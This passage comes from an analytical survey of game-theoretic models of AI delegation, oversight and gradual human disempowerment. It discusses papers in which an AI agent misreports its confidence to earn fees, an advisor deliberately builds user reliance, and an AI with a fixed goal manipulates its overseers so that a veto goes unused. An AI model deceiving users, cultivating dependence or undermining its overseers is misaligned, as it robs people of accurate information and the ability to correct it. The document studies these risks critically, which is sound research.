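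The calculation also assumes that nobody corrects errors along the way. If a check after each hand-over recovers half of what was lost, the loss per step falls to 1 per cent, and twenty steps preserve 82 per cent of the original intent. If the first principal instead reviews the work after every five steps and fully restores the original intent, the loss never exceeds about 10 per cent.

But correction requires someone who can still recognise an error, and delegation can weaken that ability. Managers who no longer plan rotas get worse at judging them, and an agent far down the chain may never see the original request. Suppose an unchecked hand-over loses 10 per cent of the intent, and the check on the first one recovers 80 per cent of that loss, so the first hand-over preserves 98 per cent, as before. Now suppose each hand-over also makes the next check a tenth less effective than the last.

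| Hand-overs | Intent preserved if checks stay as good | Intent preserved if checks weaken |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 98% | 98% |
| 5 | 90% | 84% |
| 10 | 82% | 61% |
| 20 | 67% | 26% |

In the second chain, the loss per hand-over grows from 2 per cent to almost 9 per cent by the twentieth hand-over. A model with a fixed probability of error leaves out this growth because it has no variable for the checker's ability. An auditor who tested only the first hand-over would measure 98 per cent in both chains and predict 67 per cent for both.

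The result of the counterfactual test depends on how the loss happens. If all twenty hand-overs lose a little, perfecting one of them raises the total retained only from 67 to 68 per cent, so the failure is structural. If one hand-over garbles the instruction and the others pass it on faithfully, perfecting that one would have prevented the harm, so the failure is a single bad delegation within a long chain.

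### Asking before acting

The four formal models closest to this process, described below, appeared between October 2025 and October 2026. They are too recent for a defender of the early research to cite them as part of it, but they show how much of a cascade a model can represent.

*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) studies what the International AI Safety Report calls passive loss of control. This can happen because people trust a system too much, or because its decisions are too numerous or complex for them to follow. In the game, an AI agent and a human move at the same time. The agent either acts alone or asks, and the human either trusts it or oversees it. An existing AI system, which nobody retrains, proposes each action. If the agent asks and the human oversees, the human can replace the action or shut the system down. Otherwise the action goes ahead, so the human cannot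 control an agent that never asks.

The paper's main theorem applies to Markov potential games. In these games, play moves through a series of situations, and whenever the human or the agent gains by changing only its own policy, a single function, Φ, rises by the same amount. The human's total payoff is Φ plus a remainder that depends only on the agent's policy.

If the agent used to ask in some situation and now gains by acting alone, Φ rises by the amount of that gain. Overman and Bayati assume that the human's remainder does not fall when the agent stops asking, which excludes cases where the human benefits from the questions themselves. The human's total payoff therefore can't fall. They extend this to a series of such changes, so an agent that becomes more independent one step at a time never leaves the human worse off.

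Under these conditions, a cascade of this kind could not harm the principal. But the simplest way to meet them is to give both players the same reward, which makes the theorem almost trivial, as Overman and Bayati acknowledge. They also consider rewards that differ from a common reward by up to κ in each round. A switch that benefits the agent can then reduce the human's total reward by up to 4κ/(1 − γ), where γ is the weight each player puts on a round relative to the one before. If γ is 0.99 and κ is 0.01, the human loses at most 4 out of a possible total of 100, if each round is worth at most 1.

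A long series of switches doesn't multiply this loss as long as the rewards stay that close, because the human's total payoff never differs from the agent's by more than half that loss. Small losses do accumulate in the twenty-step chain, because each agent there only has to satisfy the one before it, whereas every step in the Oversight Game has to benefit an agent who wants nearly what the first principal wants.

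Overman and Bayati tested the game on tasks in which an AI assistant uses tools such as email and payment services. They trained one language model as the agent and another as the human overseer. No real people took part. In 30 new scenarios, the agent asked the overseer in 99.4 per cent of risky situations on average and in 3.9 per cent of safe ones. The situation changes from round to round in these tests, but the overseer's ability to correct a risky action doesn't decline with disuse.

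### An agent paid for being chosen

An agent whose maker earns money from its use does not share the user's reward. *The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an agent that collects a fee whenever a user delegates a task to it, whether or not it succeeds. The agent knows whether it is likely to succeed and reports either high or low confidence. The user can also do the task herself, which takes more effort but always works. If success is worth 10 to her, she values the effort of doing the task herself at 4, and the fee is 1, she should delegate only when the agent's chance of success is above 70 per cent.

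The game has two rounds, and between them the user updates her beliefs about how honest and capable the agent is. She sees how well the agent performs only if she delegates.

Arghal and colleagues prove that honest reporting is never an equilibrium. If the user expected every report to be honest, she would blame bad luck when an agent failed after a confident report. The agent could then claim high confidence in a task it would probably fail, collect the fee and keep its reputation. An agent may also understate its confidence, because a user who turns it down never sees it fail. In equilibrium, this happens only if the user thinks most agents are dishonest.

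They then put a language model in the agent's role and told it its true chance of success, so that any false report would come from the incentives and not from a mistake about its ability. The model claimed high confidence on 56 per cent of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. They calculate that such reports destroy 68 per cent of the gains from delegation. Even a user who fully understands the agent's incentives can't recover 71 per cent of this loss, because it comes from information that the reports no longer contain.

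The result shows how checks can weaken even when people are neither tired nor careless, because the agent supplies the information that the principal needs to judge it. But this game has a safeguard that a cascade may lack, since a user who stops trusting the agent can always do the task herself, as well and as easily as before. For example, the head of a hospital that stopped planning its own rotas years ago may not have that choice.

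### Influence that grows with use

*Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel* (Oberman, 2026) treats a person's reliance on an AI as something the AI can change. The players are one person and one advisor that can only send messages. The share of the person's behaviour that follows the advice is ε. After each message, ε becomes (1 − δ)ε + η(1 − ε), where η is the strength with which the message builds reliance and δ is the rate at which reliance fades. The person can always ignore the advice and so keeps formal authority, while ε is close to what Aghion and Tirole would call the advisor's real authority.

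Oberman gives the example of a driver who asks an assistant for directions. The directions are usually right, so the driver stops checking them, and a year later can't find the way without the assistant.

The advisor's reward is the person's approval, which rises with ε because people who rely on an advisor question it less. In each round, the advisor can give the most helpful answer, which adds nothing to reliance, or send a slightly less helpful message that builds reliance. In Oberman's example, the reliance-building message lowers approval by 0.1 in the current round. If ε starts at zero and doesn't fade, the message also raises approval by 0.01 in every later round. If each round counts 0.95 times as much as the one before and the relationship never ends, those later gains total 0.19, which is more than the immediate loss, so the advisor does better by sending the message.

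If the system's memory resets after 15 rounds, the later gains from an opening message are worth 0.097, and the advisor does best to give helpful answers throughout. With 16 rounds, they are worth 0.102, and the advisor does better by building reliance first. Without resets, it builds reliance for 64 rounds, until ε passes 47 per cent, and then stops because ε has too little room left to rise to justify the sacrifice. A more patient advisor, with a weight of 0.99, continues until ε reaches about 90 per cent.

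Oberman proves that no limit based only on the initial level of influence can rule out a nearly total loss of control, because the interaction changes that level. A system can therefore pass a safety check at launch and later take over most of a person's decisions. A permanent cap on ε limits how much further control the person can lose, and short enough sessions remove the motive to build reliance. Neither measure reverses the effects of advice the person has already followed. Oberman also notes that the people who would enforce a cap use AI themselves, so their institution may not stay independent of AI influence.

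The theorem about the advisor's motive doesn't fit the driver's case very well. It assumes that a helpful answer never increases reliance, but the driver comes to rely on the assistant because its answers are good. The general equation allows for this, since η could be positive for helpful answers too. Reliance would then grow without the advisor choosing to encourage it, which would be closer to a cascade.

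### A veto that nobody uses

Formal authority can also become empty when the AI has a good goal and no competitor. *The Veto Variable* (Clark, 2026) models an AI whose goal is human welfare and the people who can override it. Clark assumes that the AI's goal is settled, meaning that the AI expects an override would neither teach it anything nor correct its mistakes. To the AI, an override is then only a loss. If an override has a 5 per cent chance of happening and would prevent 40 per cent of what the AI is trying to achieve, the expected loss is 2 per cent of what it is trying to achieve.

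The AI can reduce this loss by making itself indispensable, by influencing or removing the people who hold the veto, or by complying so that people have less reason to intervene. Its goal rules out removing the population whose welfare it wants to promote, but not arranging for the veto to go unused, which would leave human authority formally in place but not exercised.

Clark's main point is that the goal itself may not prevent this, because the harm that manipulation does to the overseers may count for too little. Suppose 100 people oversee a system that serves a million, and manipulation halves each overseer's welfare. Total welfare falls by 0.005 per cent, far less than the 2 per cent that the AI could recover. Even if the overseers lost all their welfare, there would have to be 20,000 of them for the harm to equal the gain.

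This argument depends on adding up everyone's welfare and counting only the overseers as victims. It fails if the AI treats people's autonomy as a limit that no benefit can outweigh, if everyone is worse off under overseers whom an AI has captured, or if the AI expects to make mistakes and wants people to catch them. Clark accepts that it is disputed whether real systems hold settled goals.

The calculation compares options at a single moment and does not model change over time. Clark also points out that the incentive weakens as an override becomes less likely, because the AI has less left to gain. The veto may therefore weaken without disappearing. Although this AI has no malice, it deliberately manages the people who oversee it, so the case is more like a seizure of control than a cascade. Convincing that one AI of the value of correction would prevent the harm, so the harm is not structural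 by the counterfactual test.

### Hand-offs between language models

In *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) built chains of AI agents. In one experiment, the first agent, acting as an engineer, read a technical report on a product and explained it to a second agent, which wrote an advertisement. A third agent polished the text. Each later agent saw only the previous agent's output. GPT-5 then compared the advertisement with the report and scored the change in meaning from 1 (no change) to 10 (invention).

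The researchers ran the chain three times on each of five reports. The average scores were 5.67, 6.33, 6.33, 6.33 and 7.33. On their scale, a score of 4 to 6 means the text leaves out important limits, for example by advertising a watch as ready for the beach when it is waterproof only in pools. A score of 7 or 8 means severe inaccuracy, such as a general promise of battery life that only a laboratory test supports.

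The meaning clearly changed, but the study's design can't show how much of the change came from the hand-offs. Advertisements tend to exaggerate, and the researchers report no comparison with a single agent that wrote the advertisement directly from the report. They also scored only the final text, so the results don't show whether the loss grew with each step. Huang and colleagues suggest that letting every agent see all the earlier work could help, but it would take considerably more computing.

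A second experiment tested the checks. Five agents worked in sequence on a patient's treatment plan. The second recommended the plan that clinical guidelines supported, and the third, playing a biased senior doctor, recommended a worse one. The fourth checked for allergies, wrong doses and treatments that the patient's condition strictly ruled out, and the fifth made the final decision. The chain chose the correct plan in all ten runs that did not mention the doctor's status. In ten more runs, the instructions to the last two agents described the doctor as highly experienced but warned that experts can be wrong, and the chain chose the worse plan every time.

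The auditor's task was narrow, so it was never a strong check on the doctor's reasoning. But the task was the same in both conditions, and a few words about status reversed the auditor's choice. The effect may be less uniform in other cases, since the researchers designed the doctor in this setup to be wrong.

Tomašev and colleagues discuss similar failures in human organisations. In aviation and medicine, a steep authority gradient, meaning a large gap in status or experience, can stop junior staff from questioning an order. People who accept an authority also develop a zone of indifference, a range of instructions they carry out without thinking. Tomašev and colleagues warn that if AI agents have a wide zone of indifference, small misunderstandings will spread quickly down a long chain. They want agents to stop and ask when a request is permitted but ambiguous, even though this slows the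 work.

### The missing link between steps

These models explain single hand-overs well. They derive why a worker would delegate without checking, why an agent would overstate its confidence and why an advisor would build reliance, instead of assuming that people are careless. Oberman and Clark also show how real authority can move while formal authority stays where it is. In both cases, however, the AI has a motive to cause this shift, and a cascade can happen without one.

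Each of the four models describes one relationship between an AI and the people who use or oversee it. The first principal is always in direct contact with the agent, so none of the models contains a chain of delegation. The experiments by Huang and colleagues do contain chains, but these have only a few links, and the experiments don't measure what is lost at each link.

The twenty-step example also assumes that checks weaken from one hand-over to the next, which reduced the preserved intent from 67 to 26 per cent. Oberman explicitly leaves out the loss of unassisted skill, and the user in the Confidence Game never loses hers. A model of the whole cascade would need a variable for the principal's ability to check, which falls with each hand-over and affects the next decision to delegate. Oberman's equation for reliance already does something similar for one person and one advisor, so the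 mathematics seems feasible. It would be harder to measure how fast the ability to check declines.

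## Institutional drift and gradual disempowerment

An institution can stop doing its job because the world around it changes while its rules stay the same. The political scientists Hacker and Pierson call this drift. Unlike a delegation cascade, it can happen without anyone handing over decisions. One of their examples is the American federal minimum wage, which loses value through inflation unless Congress raises it. If prices rise by 3 per cent a year, a fixed minimum wage buys less than half as much after 24 years.

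*Gridlock and Delegation in a Changing World* (Callander and Krehbiel, 2012) quotes a stricter definition from Hacker and Pierson (2010). Under this definition, a policy drifts if economic or social shifts substantially change its effects, and policymakers who know of alternatives still fail to update it because an intense minority pressures them or someone uses a veto.

A wider definition keeps only the first condition, so that institutional drift is any change in what an institution does that occurs because its surroundings change while its rules stay the same. This includes cases in which nobody notices that the rules need updating. For example, an American tax rule on "carried interest" originally encouraged investment in property, but managers of private equity and venture capital funds later used it to pay a lower rate of tax on their fees. This changed who benefited from the rule and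 how much it cost the Treasury, even though the rule itself stayed the same.

### Why institutions serve people

Kulveit and colleagues fear a much larger change of this kind, in which elections, markets and courts continue to exist but stop serving people. Their argument has six steps.

1. Economies, states and cultures currently give people much of what they want, but nothing guarantees that they always will.
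2. They do this partly because people steer them deliberately, for example by voting, and partly because they cannot run without human work and thought.
3. If AI takes over the work and the thinking, both kinds of influence weaken.
4. Where these systems already reward harmful results, AI will pursue the rewards more effectively than people do.
5. A loss of human influence over one system makes losses in the others more likely.
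6. If people lose influence over all of them, they may become unable to command resources or even to keep themselves alive.

Workers have received about 60 per cent of American national income for over a century, and consumer spending makes up about 70 per cent of it. Most people have money because companies need their work, and companies produce what people want because people have money to spend.

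States depend on people for taxes, soldiers and officials. Kulveit and colleagues cite the sociologist Charles Tilly, who argued that this dependence was a major reason states became more responsive to their citizens. A state that needs skilled workers and a motivated army has reason to provide schools and extend political rights. Even a totalitarian government needs people to staff its police, and they may refuse an order. AI could weaken these constraints. AI companies could pay most of the taxes, automated surveillance and weapons could replace much of the police and army, and AI systems could draft and interpret laws that few people understand.

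Culture depends on people in a different way. Ideas that ruined the communities holding them have tended to disappear with those communities. If AI systems can create ideas and spread them to one another, an idea could survive even if it destroyed the people who believed it.

The closest thing to evidence about the state comes from rentier states, which get much of their income from oil or similar sources. Kulveit and colleagues argue that these governments can be less responsive because they depend less on taxes and can buy the loyalty of elites and the army. This only partly supports the argument, because rentier states still need people to serve as soldiers and police. They show what may happen when one kind of dependence weakens, but not what would happen if every kind did. Their history before oil may also matter. Norway was already a democracy when it found oil and remained one, although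 it also kept taxing its citizens heavily.

Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that a healthy state could repair a damaged economy. First, influence can work in either direction. The tobacco industry, for example, used its wealth to shape both public policy and public attitudes. Second, a repair can move the problem elsewhere. If the state taxes AI companies to support everyone who has lost their job, people depend on the state for their income at a time when it no longer depends on them. Third, similar incentives to replace people operate in the economy, culture and the state at once.

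The result could be relative disempowerment, in which people are richer than today but have little say in what happens, or absolute disempowerment, in which they struggle to get food and energy because AI systems outbid them. Neither outcome requires an AI to plan to seize power. Governments and companies would deliberately decide to use AI, so much of the process is not drift in the strict sense. The drift is that elections and property rights would achieve less once those decisions had changed the conditions that made these institutions effective.

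### An equilibrium that undermines itself

Game theorists often model a lasting institution as an equilibrium, which makes institutional change hard to explain. If nobody inside has a reason to behave differently, change seems to require a shock from outside.

Greif and Laitin (2004), in *A Theory of Endogenous Institutional Change*, solve this problem by adding quasi-parameters to the usual parameters and variables of a game. The analyst treats parameters, such as the players' wealth, as fixed, while the players' choices determine the variables. Quasi-parameters are conditions that players treat as fixed but slowly alter through their own play. A small change in a quasi-parameter usually leaves behaviour as it was, because the players don't notice the change, don't understand it or didn't expect it.

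Suppose the two AI systems that can keep a deal or cheat face that choice every year, and each values a payoff next year at 0.6 times the same payoff now. Each keeps the deal until the other cheats. Keeping it is worth 3/(1 − 0.6) = 7.5 to each. Cheating is worth 5 in the first year and 1 in every later year, or 6.5 after discounting, so both keep the deal.

Suppose that each system learns more of the other's secrets as they work together, so that the reward for cheating a partner who keeps the deal rises by 0.2 a year. Cheating becomes the better choice once this reward exceeds 6. The reward is exactly 6 in the sixth year and 6.2 in the seventh, when both systems cheat. Working together has raised the reward for cheating enough to end the cooperation, without any change outside the relationship.

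Greif and Laitin call an institution self-undermining if the range of conditions under which it is an equilibrium shrinks over time, even while everyone still follows it. Other institutions are self-reinforcing. A public pension helps people live longer and gives them less reason to have children who will support them in old age. With more pensioners and fewer workers, the pension becomes a worse bargain, but political support for it grows because more of the voters are old.

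Behaviour can remain the same for a long time while a quasi-parameter changes. People have limited attention and can't observe every relevant fact, so they take other people's habits as a guide. Even those who notice the change may continue as before because they don't know what everyone else would do instead. When behaviour finally changes, the change can look like a sudden crisis even though its cause was gradual.

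The example of the two AI systems depends on the players' lack of foresight. If both knew they would cheat in the seventh year, neither would have a reason to keep the deal in the sixth, because there would be no later cooperation to protect. The same reasoning applies to every earlier year, so the deal would collapse at once.

### Delegation as a remedy for drift

Callander and Krehbiel model drift caused by changes in the outside world. Their game has a legislature, an agency and two periods. A policy's outcome is the policy plus the state of the world. The state is 0 in the first period, and before the second it moves up or down by a fixed amount, with equal probability. Each legislator has an ideal outcome, and their loss is the square of the distance between the ideal and actual outcomes. To pass a new law, the median legislator needs the support of two others, one on each side.

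Suppose these three legislators have ideal outcomes of −1, 0 and 1, the law sets the policy at 0, and a change in the world will shift the outcome by 0.5. If the shift is upward, the outcome becomes 0.5. The median legislator wants to return it to 0, but the legislator at 1 prefers 0.5 and blocks the correction. If the shift is downward, the legislator at −1 blocks the correction. Either way, the result meets Hacker and Pierson's stricter definition of drift.

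Before the legislators know which way the world will move, however, the uncertainty lowers each one's payoff by 0.25 on average. All three can avoid this loss by letting an agency with an ideal outcome of 0 adjust the policy when the world changes. If the world then moves up, the legislator at 1 would like to cancel the delegation, but the rule that caused the gridlock also prevents cancelling it without the others' agreement.

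Perfect stability is possible in Callander and Krehbiel's model (final version, *American Journal of Political Science*, 2014) but rare in equilibrium. The legislators who control the agenda can usually arrange the delegation to benefit themselves at the others' expense, which leaves some fluctuation in place. *Policy Decay and Political Competition* (Callander and Martin, 2025) adds rivalry between parties. When an old policy urgently needs repair, the majority party can use its control over the new proposal to get more of what it wants, and the minority party may obstruct the repair to gain an advantage at the next election.

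Game theorists began modelling drift well before anyone wrote about gradual disempowerment. But the legislators in Callander and Krehbiel's model keep their preferences and their votes however the world changes, and delegation helps them only because the agency's aims are known and fixed. If the agency were an AI system that legislators were slowly losing the ability to check, delegating to it to remedy drift could be the first step of a delegation cascade.

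### When citizens lose their bargaining power

Suppose a government spends 20 units a year on things its citizens want, such as schools and fair courts. It does so only because they would otherwise withhold revenue by striking or refusing to pay tax, and it continues as long as they can withhold at least 20 units. They can withhold 60 at first, but that amount falls by 5 each year as AI takes over more of their work.

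| Year | Revenue citizens can withhold | Cost of concessions | Government's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 20 | Concede |
| 4 | 40 | 20 | Concede |
| 8 | 20 | 20 | Concede |
| 9 | 15 | 20 | Refuse |

The government behaves the same way through year 8, so anyone who judged it by its conduct would see nothing wrong. Yet its arrangement with the citizens becomes more fragile every year. In year 0, the concessions would end only if the citizens' bargaining power suddenly fell by more than 40. In year 7, a sudden fall of just over 5 would be enough.

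The sum that citizens can withhold is a quasi-parameter if the arrangement itself reduces it. This could happen if good schools and fair courts attract the companies that build the AI. If the AI comes entirely from abroad, the sum is an ordinary parameter that changes for reasons outside the arrangement, as in Callander and Krehbiel's model.

The example can also include the reinforcement that Kulveit and colleagues describe. Suppose a government that depends less on its citizens gains more influence over the news, which makes strikes harder to organise. If the sum therefore falls by 5 in the first year, 6 in the second, 7 in the third and so on, it reaches 15 in year 6 instead of year 9.

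Citizens who see this coming would want the government to promise that the concessions will continue. The government might promise this in year 0, but in year 9 it would save 5 by breaking its promise, and the citizens would have no stronger threat to make. This is a commitment problem caused by shifting power. Robert Powell presented such problems as an explanation of war in 2006. A side that is growing stronger cannot commit to holding back later, so a declining side may prefer to fight while it still has a chance. CLR's research agenda draws on Powell's work in its own account of conflict between AI systems.

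Powell's argument helps explain why the citizens can't get a lasting deal, but it also suggests that they might fight early, depending on the costs. If they did nothing, they would receive 180 over 30 years, since the concessions last for nine years. If they won lasting control over the government's AI systems, they could secure 20 a year, or 600. Suppose a general strike costs them 150, and they still receive the 180 if it fails. With a 40 per cent chance of success, the strike gains them 168 on average before costs, so it is worthwhile. With a 30 per cent chance, it gains them only 126, and they do better to accept the decline.

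This calculation treats the citizens as one player. But each striker would lose wages while hardly affecting the chance of success, so a strike that would benefit the citizens as a group might never begin. Greif and Laitin list this free-rider problem among the reasons people fail to coordinate on new behaviour.

The citizens could also ask for more while they are strong. They can withhold 360 over the first nine years, twice what the concessions cost, so they might obtain larger payments and save some of them. According to Powell, slow shifts in power are less likely to cause war than sudden ones, because the rising side can buy off the declining side as power shifts. But the savings are useful later only if the government continues to protect its citizens' property when it no longer needs them, and it can't commit to that either.

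The citizens can therefore understand the whole process and still lose their influence. The government has a reason to make concessions in each year through year 8, so foresight does not end them early, even though it immediately ended the deal between the two AI systems.

In year 9, this failure is structural by the counterfactual test if the test counts only changes that leave the party making them no worse off. The government would lose 5 by continuing the concessions, and the citizens cannot restore them by themselves.

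### Who ends up with the power?

In the example, the citizens lose power and the government gains it. This supports an objection Tom Davidson makes in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*. He accepts that a state may neglect people whose work has lost its value. But unless AI systems are misaligned, he expects the process to leave power with a small number of capital owners, executives and officials rather than disempower everyone.

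Davidson's economic argument is that income still has to go to someone. If human work earns nothing, income goes to the owners of capital, who are people. AI systems might earn wages too, but competition between them could push their wages down to the cost of running them, and governments could tax whatever was left. He thinks universal disempowerment is possible even if researchers solve alignment, but he guesses that it is ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI.

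Kulveit replied in the discussion below the notes that much depends on what "aligned" means. He agreed with Davidson if it means AI that does what humanity would want after full reflection. But if it means AI that does what its developer wants and resolves conflicts between those wants reasonably well, he thinks gradual disempowerment could still happen, and that it might not leave any group of people in power.

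He also doubted that ownership would protect people. Property rights depend on a state to enforce them, and people without wages would rely on that state more. Davidson asked why, since property already depends completely on the state. Another participant answered that someone who loses their savings can still work, while a pensioner who loses a pension may starve. This seems right, and the citizens face the same difficulty when they try to save their concessions.

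It is harder to explain how the people at the top would lose power. Kulveit argued that a government's AI systems would probably serve the institution rather than the person who formally leads it. He compared this to the British tax authority, which still collects money in the King's name although the King has almost no say in how the government spends it. Officials would then merely approve the AI systems' decisions. Making the systems serve the president personally would turn a republic into a dictatorship, which both the state and its citizens would resist.

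One commenter pointed out that English kings did not lose their power quietly. Charles I was executed, James II was deposed, and later kings gave way partly because they knew this history. The analogy seems closer to a violent takeover followed by surrender than to a gradual loss that nobody resists. Davidson also asked why leaders who saw their control slipping would not change the goals of their AI systems. Kulveit's comparison shows that someone can keep formal power without real power, but it doesn't explain why leaders would fail to change those goals.

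A *Gradual Disempowerment* co-author suggested that safe AI systems might perform so much worse than unsafe ones that competition would stop people from using the safe ones, even after researchers had learned how to build them. This explanation would make the process more plausible, but it would also mean that Davidson is partly right, because the systems in use would be misaligned.

Davidson also asked why the economy, the state and culture, which currently serve people fairly well, would not help one another to keep doing so. The co-author replied that they could just as easily make one another worse. Feedback can amplify a change in either direction, so its existence doesn't show which outcome to expect. In the revenue example, the decline begins because AI replaces the citizens' work. Davidson in effect denies that this would be enough to start a general decline, since he expects some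 people to keep their economic power through ownership, and with it their influence over culture and the state.

On culture, Davidson argued that people would still choose what to watch and read. Those who let AI exploit their weaknesses would visibly do badly, and others would imitate the people who were thriving. Kulveit answered that culture shapes what people want. His example was anonymous social media accounts run by people in India and Pakistan who have very little money but influence US political debate and even Elon Musk's opinions. Davidson found the example interesting but noted that people would own the AI systems that produced culture, which weakens the comparison.

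Finally, Davidson argues that a gradual process leaves time to respond, and that once it has begun, people will understand the danger much better and have powerful AI to help them. He therefore thinks working on this problem now is less urgent than working on sudden takeover, which might leave no time to react.

In the revenue example, time helps citizens only if they measure their bargaining power, because they could then see it decline in the first year. If they wait until the concessions stop, they can withhold only 15, which is too little to restore the concessions. Kulveit and colleagues propose measurements of this kind, including AI's share of national income, the share of major corporate decisions that AI makes, and the complexity of new laws.

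Davidson could fairly answer that people would notice a collapse in their own wages, even if their government continued to treat them well. The decline would probably be harder to overlook in reality than in the revenue example. But noticing the decline does not solve the commitment problem, and citizens become less able to bargain for a solution while they wait. This weakens the case for postponing the work until the effects appear.

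### Does policy myopia add a model?

*Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance* (Sahoo, 2026) describes one way a government might waste this time. Policy myopia is the tendency to deal with visible crises while neglecting slower, less visible dangers.

The March 2026 paper connects three mechanisms. AI systems that compete for attention make dramatic events seem more urgent than slow ones, so governments move money and staff from prevention to emergencies. Experts in prevention then leave or move to emergency work, and the government loses the ability to plan ahead. Meanwhile, the AI systems that allocate public resources continue to follow the values people gave them years earlier, and officials no longer have the skill to challenge them. As officials become less capable, they leave more decisions to AI, which makes them even less capable.

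Most of the paper is this causal story, but an appendix contains a small mathematical model. Let C be people's capacity to question and change an AI's recommendations, and let D be the share of decisions they leave to AI. Each year, C falls by 8 per cent multiplied by D, and by another 9 per cent if people are not using that capacity. D rises as C falls, and also when AI makes dramatic events seem more urgent. If people leave half of all decisions to AI but still use their capacity, it falls by 4 per cent a year and halves in 17 years. If they leave every decision to AI and stop using their capacity, it more than halves in four years.

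The model can't show that the decline is irreversible, because no term in the equation for C can raise capacity. Training new experts, for example, has no effect. Sahoo varies the two rates and finds that capacity eventually falls below the point of no return in every case, but this follows from the form of the equation. If training restored 5 per cent of the missing capacity each year and half of all decisions were left to AI, capacity would settle at about 56 per cent of its original level. It might still collapse if people delegated more as they became less capable, but that would depend on the parameter values.

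The historical evidence is also weak. Sahoo reports that American federal spending on prevention fell from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, and from about 86 to 52 per cent of all federal spending. These percentages can't be right, because the federal government spent about $2.7 trillion in 2007, and $150 billion is less than 6 per cent of that.

Sahoo calls disempowerment a rational equilibrium, but the paper offers a causal story and a simple model of decline. The model has no players or payoffs, so it can't show that anyone's choices are rational. Sahoo acknowledges that including people who stir up outrage for their own benefit would require a game-theoretic extension.

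Sahoo's C could still be useful as part of a game. It resembles the ability to check, which the delegation models leave out. It is also a natural quasi-parameter, because officials would treat their own skill as fixed, even though their choices would slowly change it.

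## Whether better bargaining would prevent structural failures

A defender of the early research can concede that it did not describe slow, diffuse failures and still argue that it studied their remedy. If companies drop oversight because they can't agree to keep it, research on how AI systems reach and keep agreements may help to prevent that. The argument has four premises:

- (a) AI advisers that serve their users faithfully would foresee the bad outcome and warn them.
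- (b) The people they advise would prefer to avoid it.
- (c) Those people, or their AI systems, could strike a deal that avoids it and enforce the deal.
- (d) Everyone whose actions matter would be a party to the deal.

No single writer presents the argument in this form, but much of it appears in the discussion below *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like, and Robust Agent-Agnostic Processes (RAAPs)*. Critch agreed there that his Production Web, in which automated companies gradually use up what people need to live, is a bargaining failure, because everyone ends up in a system they all think is bad. So Critch, who contributed most to the critics' reply, also recommends research on bargaining to prevent structural failures. Christiano and others doubted that bargaining was the main problem.

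### When bargaining works

The economist Ronald Coase gave the classic reason for optimism in *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960). Suppose smoke from a factory costs a nearby laundry 100 a year, and a filter would cost the factory 60. If the laundry has a legal right to clean air, the factory buys the filter. If the factory has a right to pollute, the laundry can pay it between 60 and 100 to install the filter, and both gain. The factory installs the filter either way, and the law affects only who pays. Coase's argument implies that the parties will prevent any harm that costs less to prevent than to suffer, if bargaining costs nothing and they can enforce their contracts. He didn't believe real bargaining was free, and wanted economists to study what makes it costly.

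In the ten-firm game, each firm gets 0 if all ten keep human oversight and −7 if all ten drop it. Under Coase's conditions, they would all sign a contract to keep oversight.

Roger Myerson and Mark Satterthwaite proved in 1983 that private information can prevent worthwhile deals even between two parties. Suppose an AI company wants to pay a rival to delay a risky release. Only the rival knows what the delay would cost it, and only the company knows what the delay is worth to it. Each amount is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 100. The rival could get a higher price by overstating its cost, and the company could get a lower one by understating the delay's value. According to the theorem, no procedure can guarantee a deal whenever the delay is worth more than it costs, if both sides take part voluntarily and nobody subsidises them.

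With these numbers, the best possible procedure produces a deal only when the value exceeds the cost by at least 25. About 44 per cent of worthwhile deals fail, but these are the least valuable ones, so the companies still get 84 per cent of the possible gain.

The theorem also applies only when there is some doubt about whether a deal is worthwhile. If both companies knew that the delay was worth more than 100 to the buyer, they could always agree on a price of 100. Private information is therefore a smaller obstacle to preventing a catastrophe that everyone expects than to preventing a modest or disputed danger. Slow failures may look modest or disputed until late, so preventing them through bargaining depends heavily on whether anyone can forecast them.

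### Whether advisers would give warning

Carl Shulman, a co-author of the AI race model, argued in the same discussion that faithful AI advisers would basically rule out the Production Web. AI systems aligned well enough not to lie about a coming extermination would tell the leaders of the major powers that unregulated AI was going to kill them and everyone else. Shulman thought these governments were few enough to bargain with one another and rich enough to accept large costs. At the time, the United States, its NATO allies and Japan produced over $40 trillion of a world economy of more than $130 trillion, and China produced over $14 trillion. These governments had also regulated companies and invaded small countries for much less serious reasons.

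Critch was less confident. He estimated at least a 10 per cent chance that, this century, two or more cultures would each keep reducing their control over AI until humanity died out. He put the chance of a takeover by a single system at about 3 per cent at most.

Another commenter described a version of Critch's flash war in which the AI advisers mean well but are bad at bargaining. They persuade their leaders to adopt hair-trigger threats, and the leaders believe them because they outperform people at so many other things. Shulman found it implausible that leaders would delegate so completely to such incompetent systems. He also expected an AI that powerful to give reasonable forecasts of the risk. The commenter replied that leaders might be able to judge their systems' competence only because researchers on AI cooperation had already developed ways to test it. If so, that early research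 could improve both the systems' warnings about risk and the deals they negotiate.

A similar debate took place in 2025 about gradual disempowerment. One sceptic of that danger expected people to ask their AI systems where a way of governing would lead, and to choose a different one if the answer was that they would lose all their power. Others gave several reasons why this might fail:

- An adviser might confirm that its user was losing power and that only massive reform of the government would help, but then refuse to assist because its overseers would object.
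- Companies might build systems that are excellent at profitable work and poor at understanding slow institutional change.
- An organisation that waits hours or weeks for people to consider advice might lose to one whose AI can simulate the whole meeting in seconds.

The sceptic replied to the last point that people would not need to approve every decision, because they could let a faithful AI run the organisation and ask it only whether they were about to lose control. Davidson goes further in *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, arguing that people are often selfish and incompetent, and that not handing control to an aligned AI could be a grave mistake. Both arguments assume that the AI stays faithful while it makes decisions that nobody reviews.

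### A manager that stops checking in

The exchange between Critch and Christiano centred on that assumption. Christiano asked why shareholders would die in the Production Web if the AI managing each company was trying to benefit them. He argued that an aligned manager could produce as efficiently as any other, then spend the proceeds on what its shareholders wanted. If food or oxygen became scarce, it would work as hard to secure them as it had to build factories. It would also have good reason to explain the situation to its board.

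Critch answered that the board would already have told the automated chief executive not to. At first, the AI meets the board regularly, and these meetings keep its decisions close to what the board wants. The meetings also slow the company down, so the board asks for fewer of them. The AI may warn that its decisions will get worse, but the board tells it to carry on. Every board wishes the others would stop doing this, but they fail to reach an agreement. Critch mentioned antitrust law, which restricts agreements between competitors, as one obstacle.

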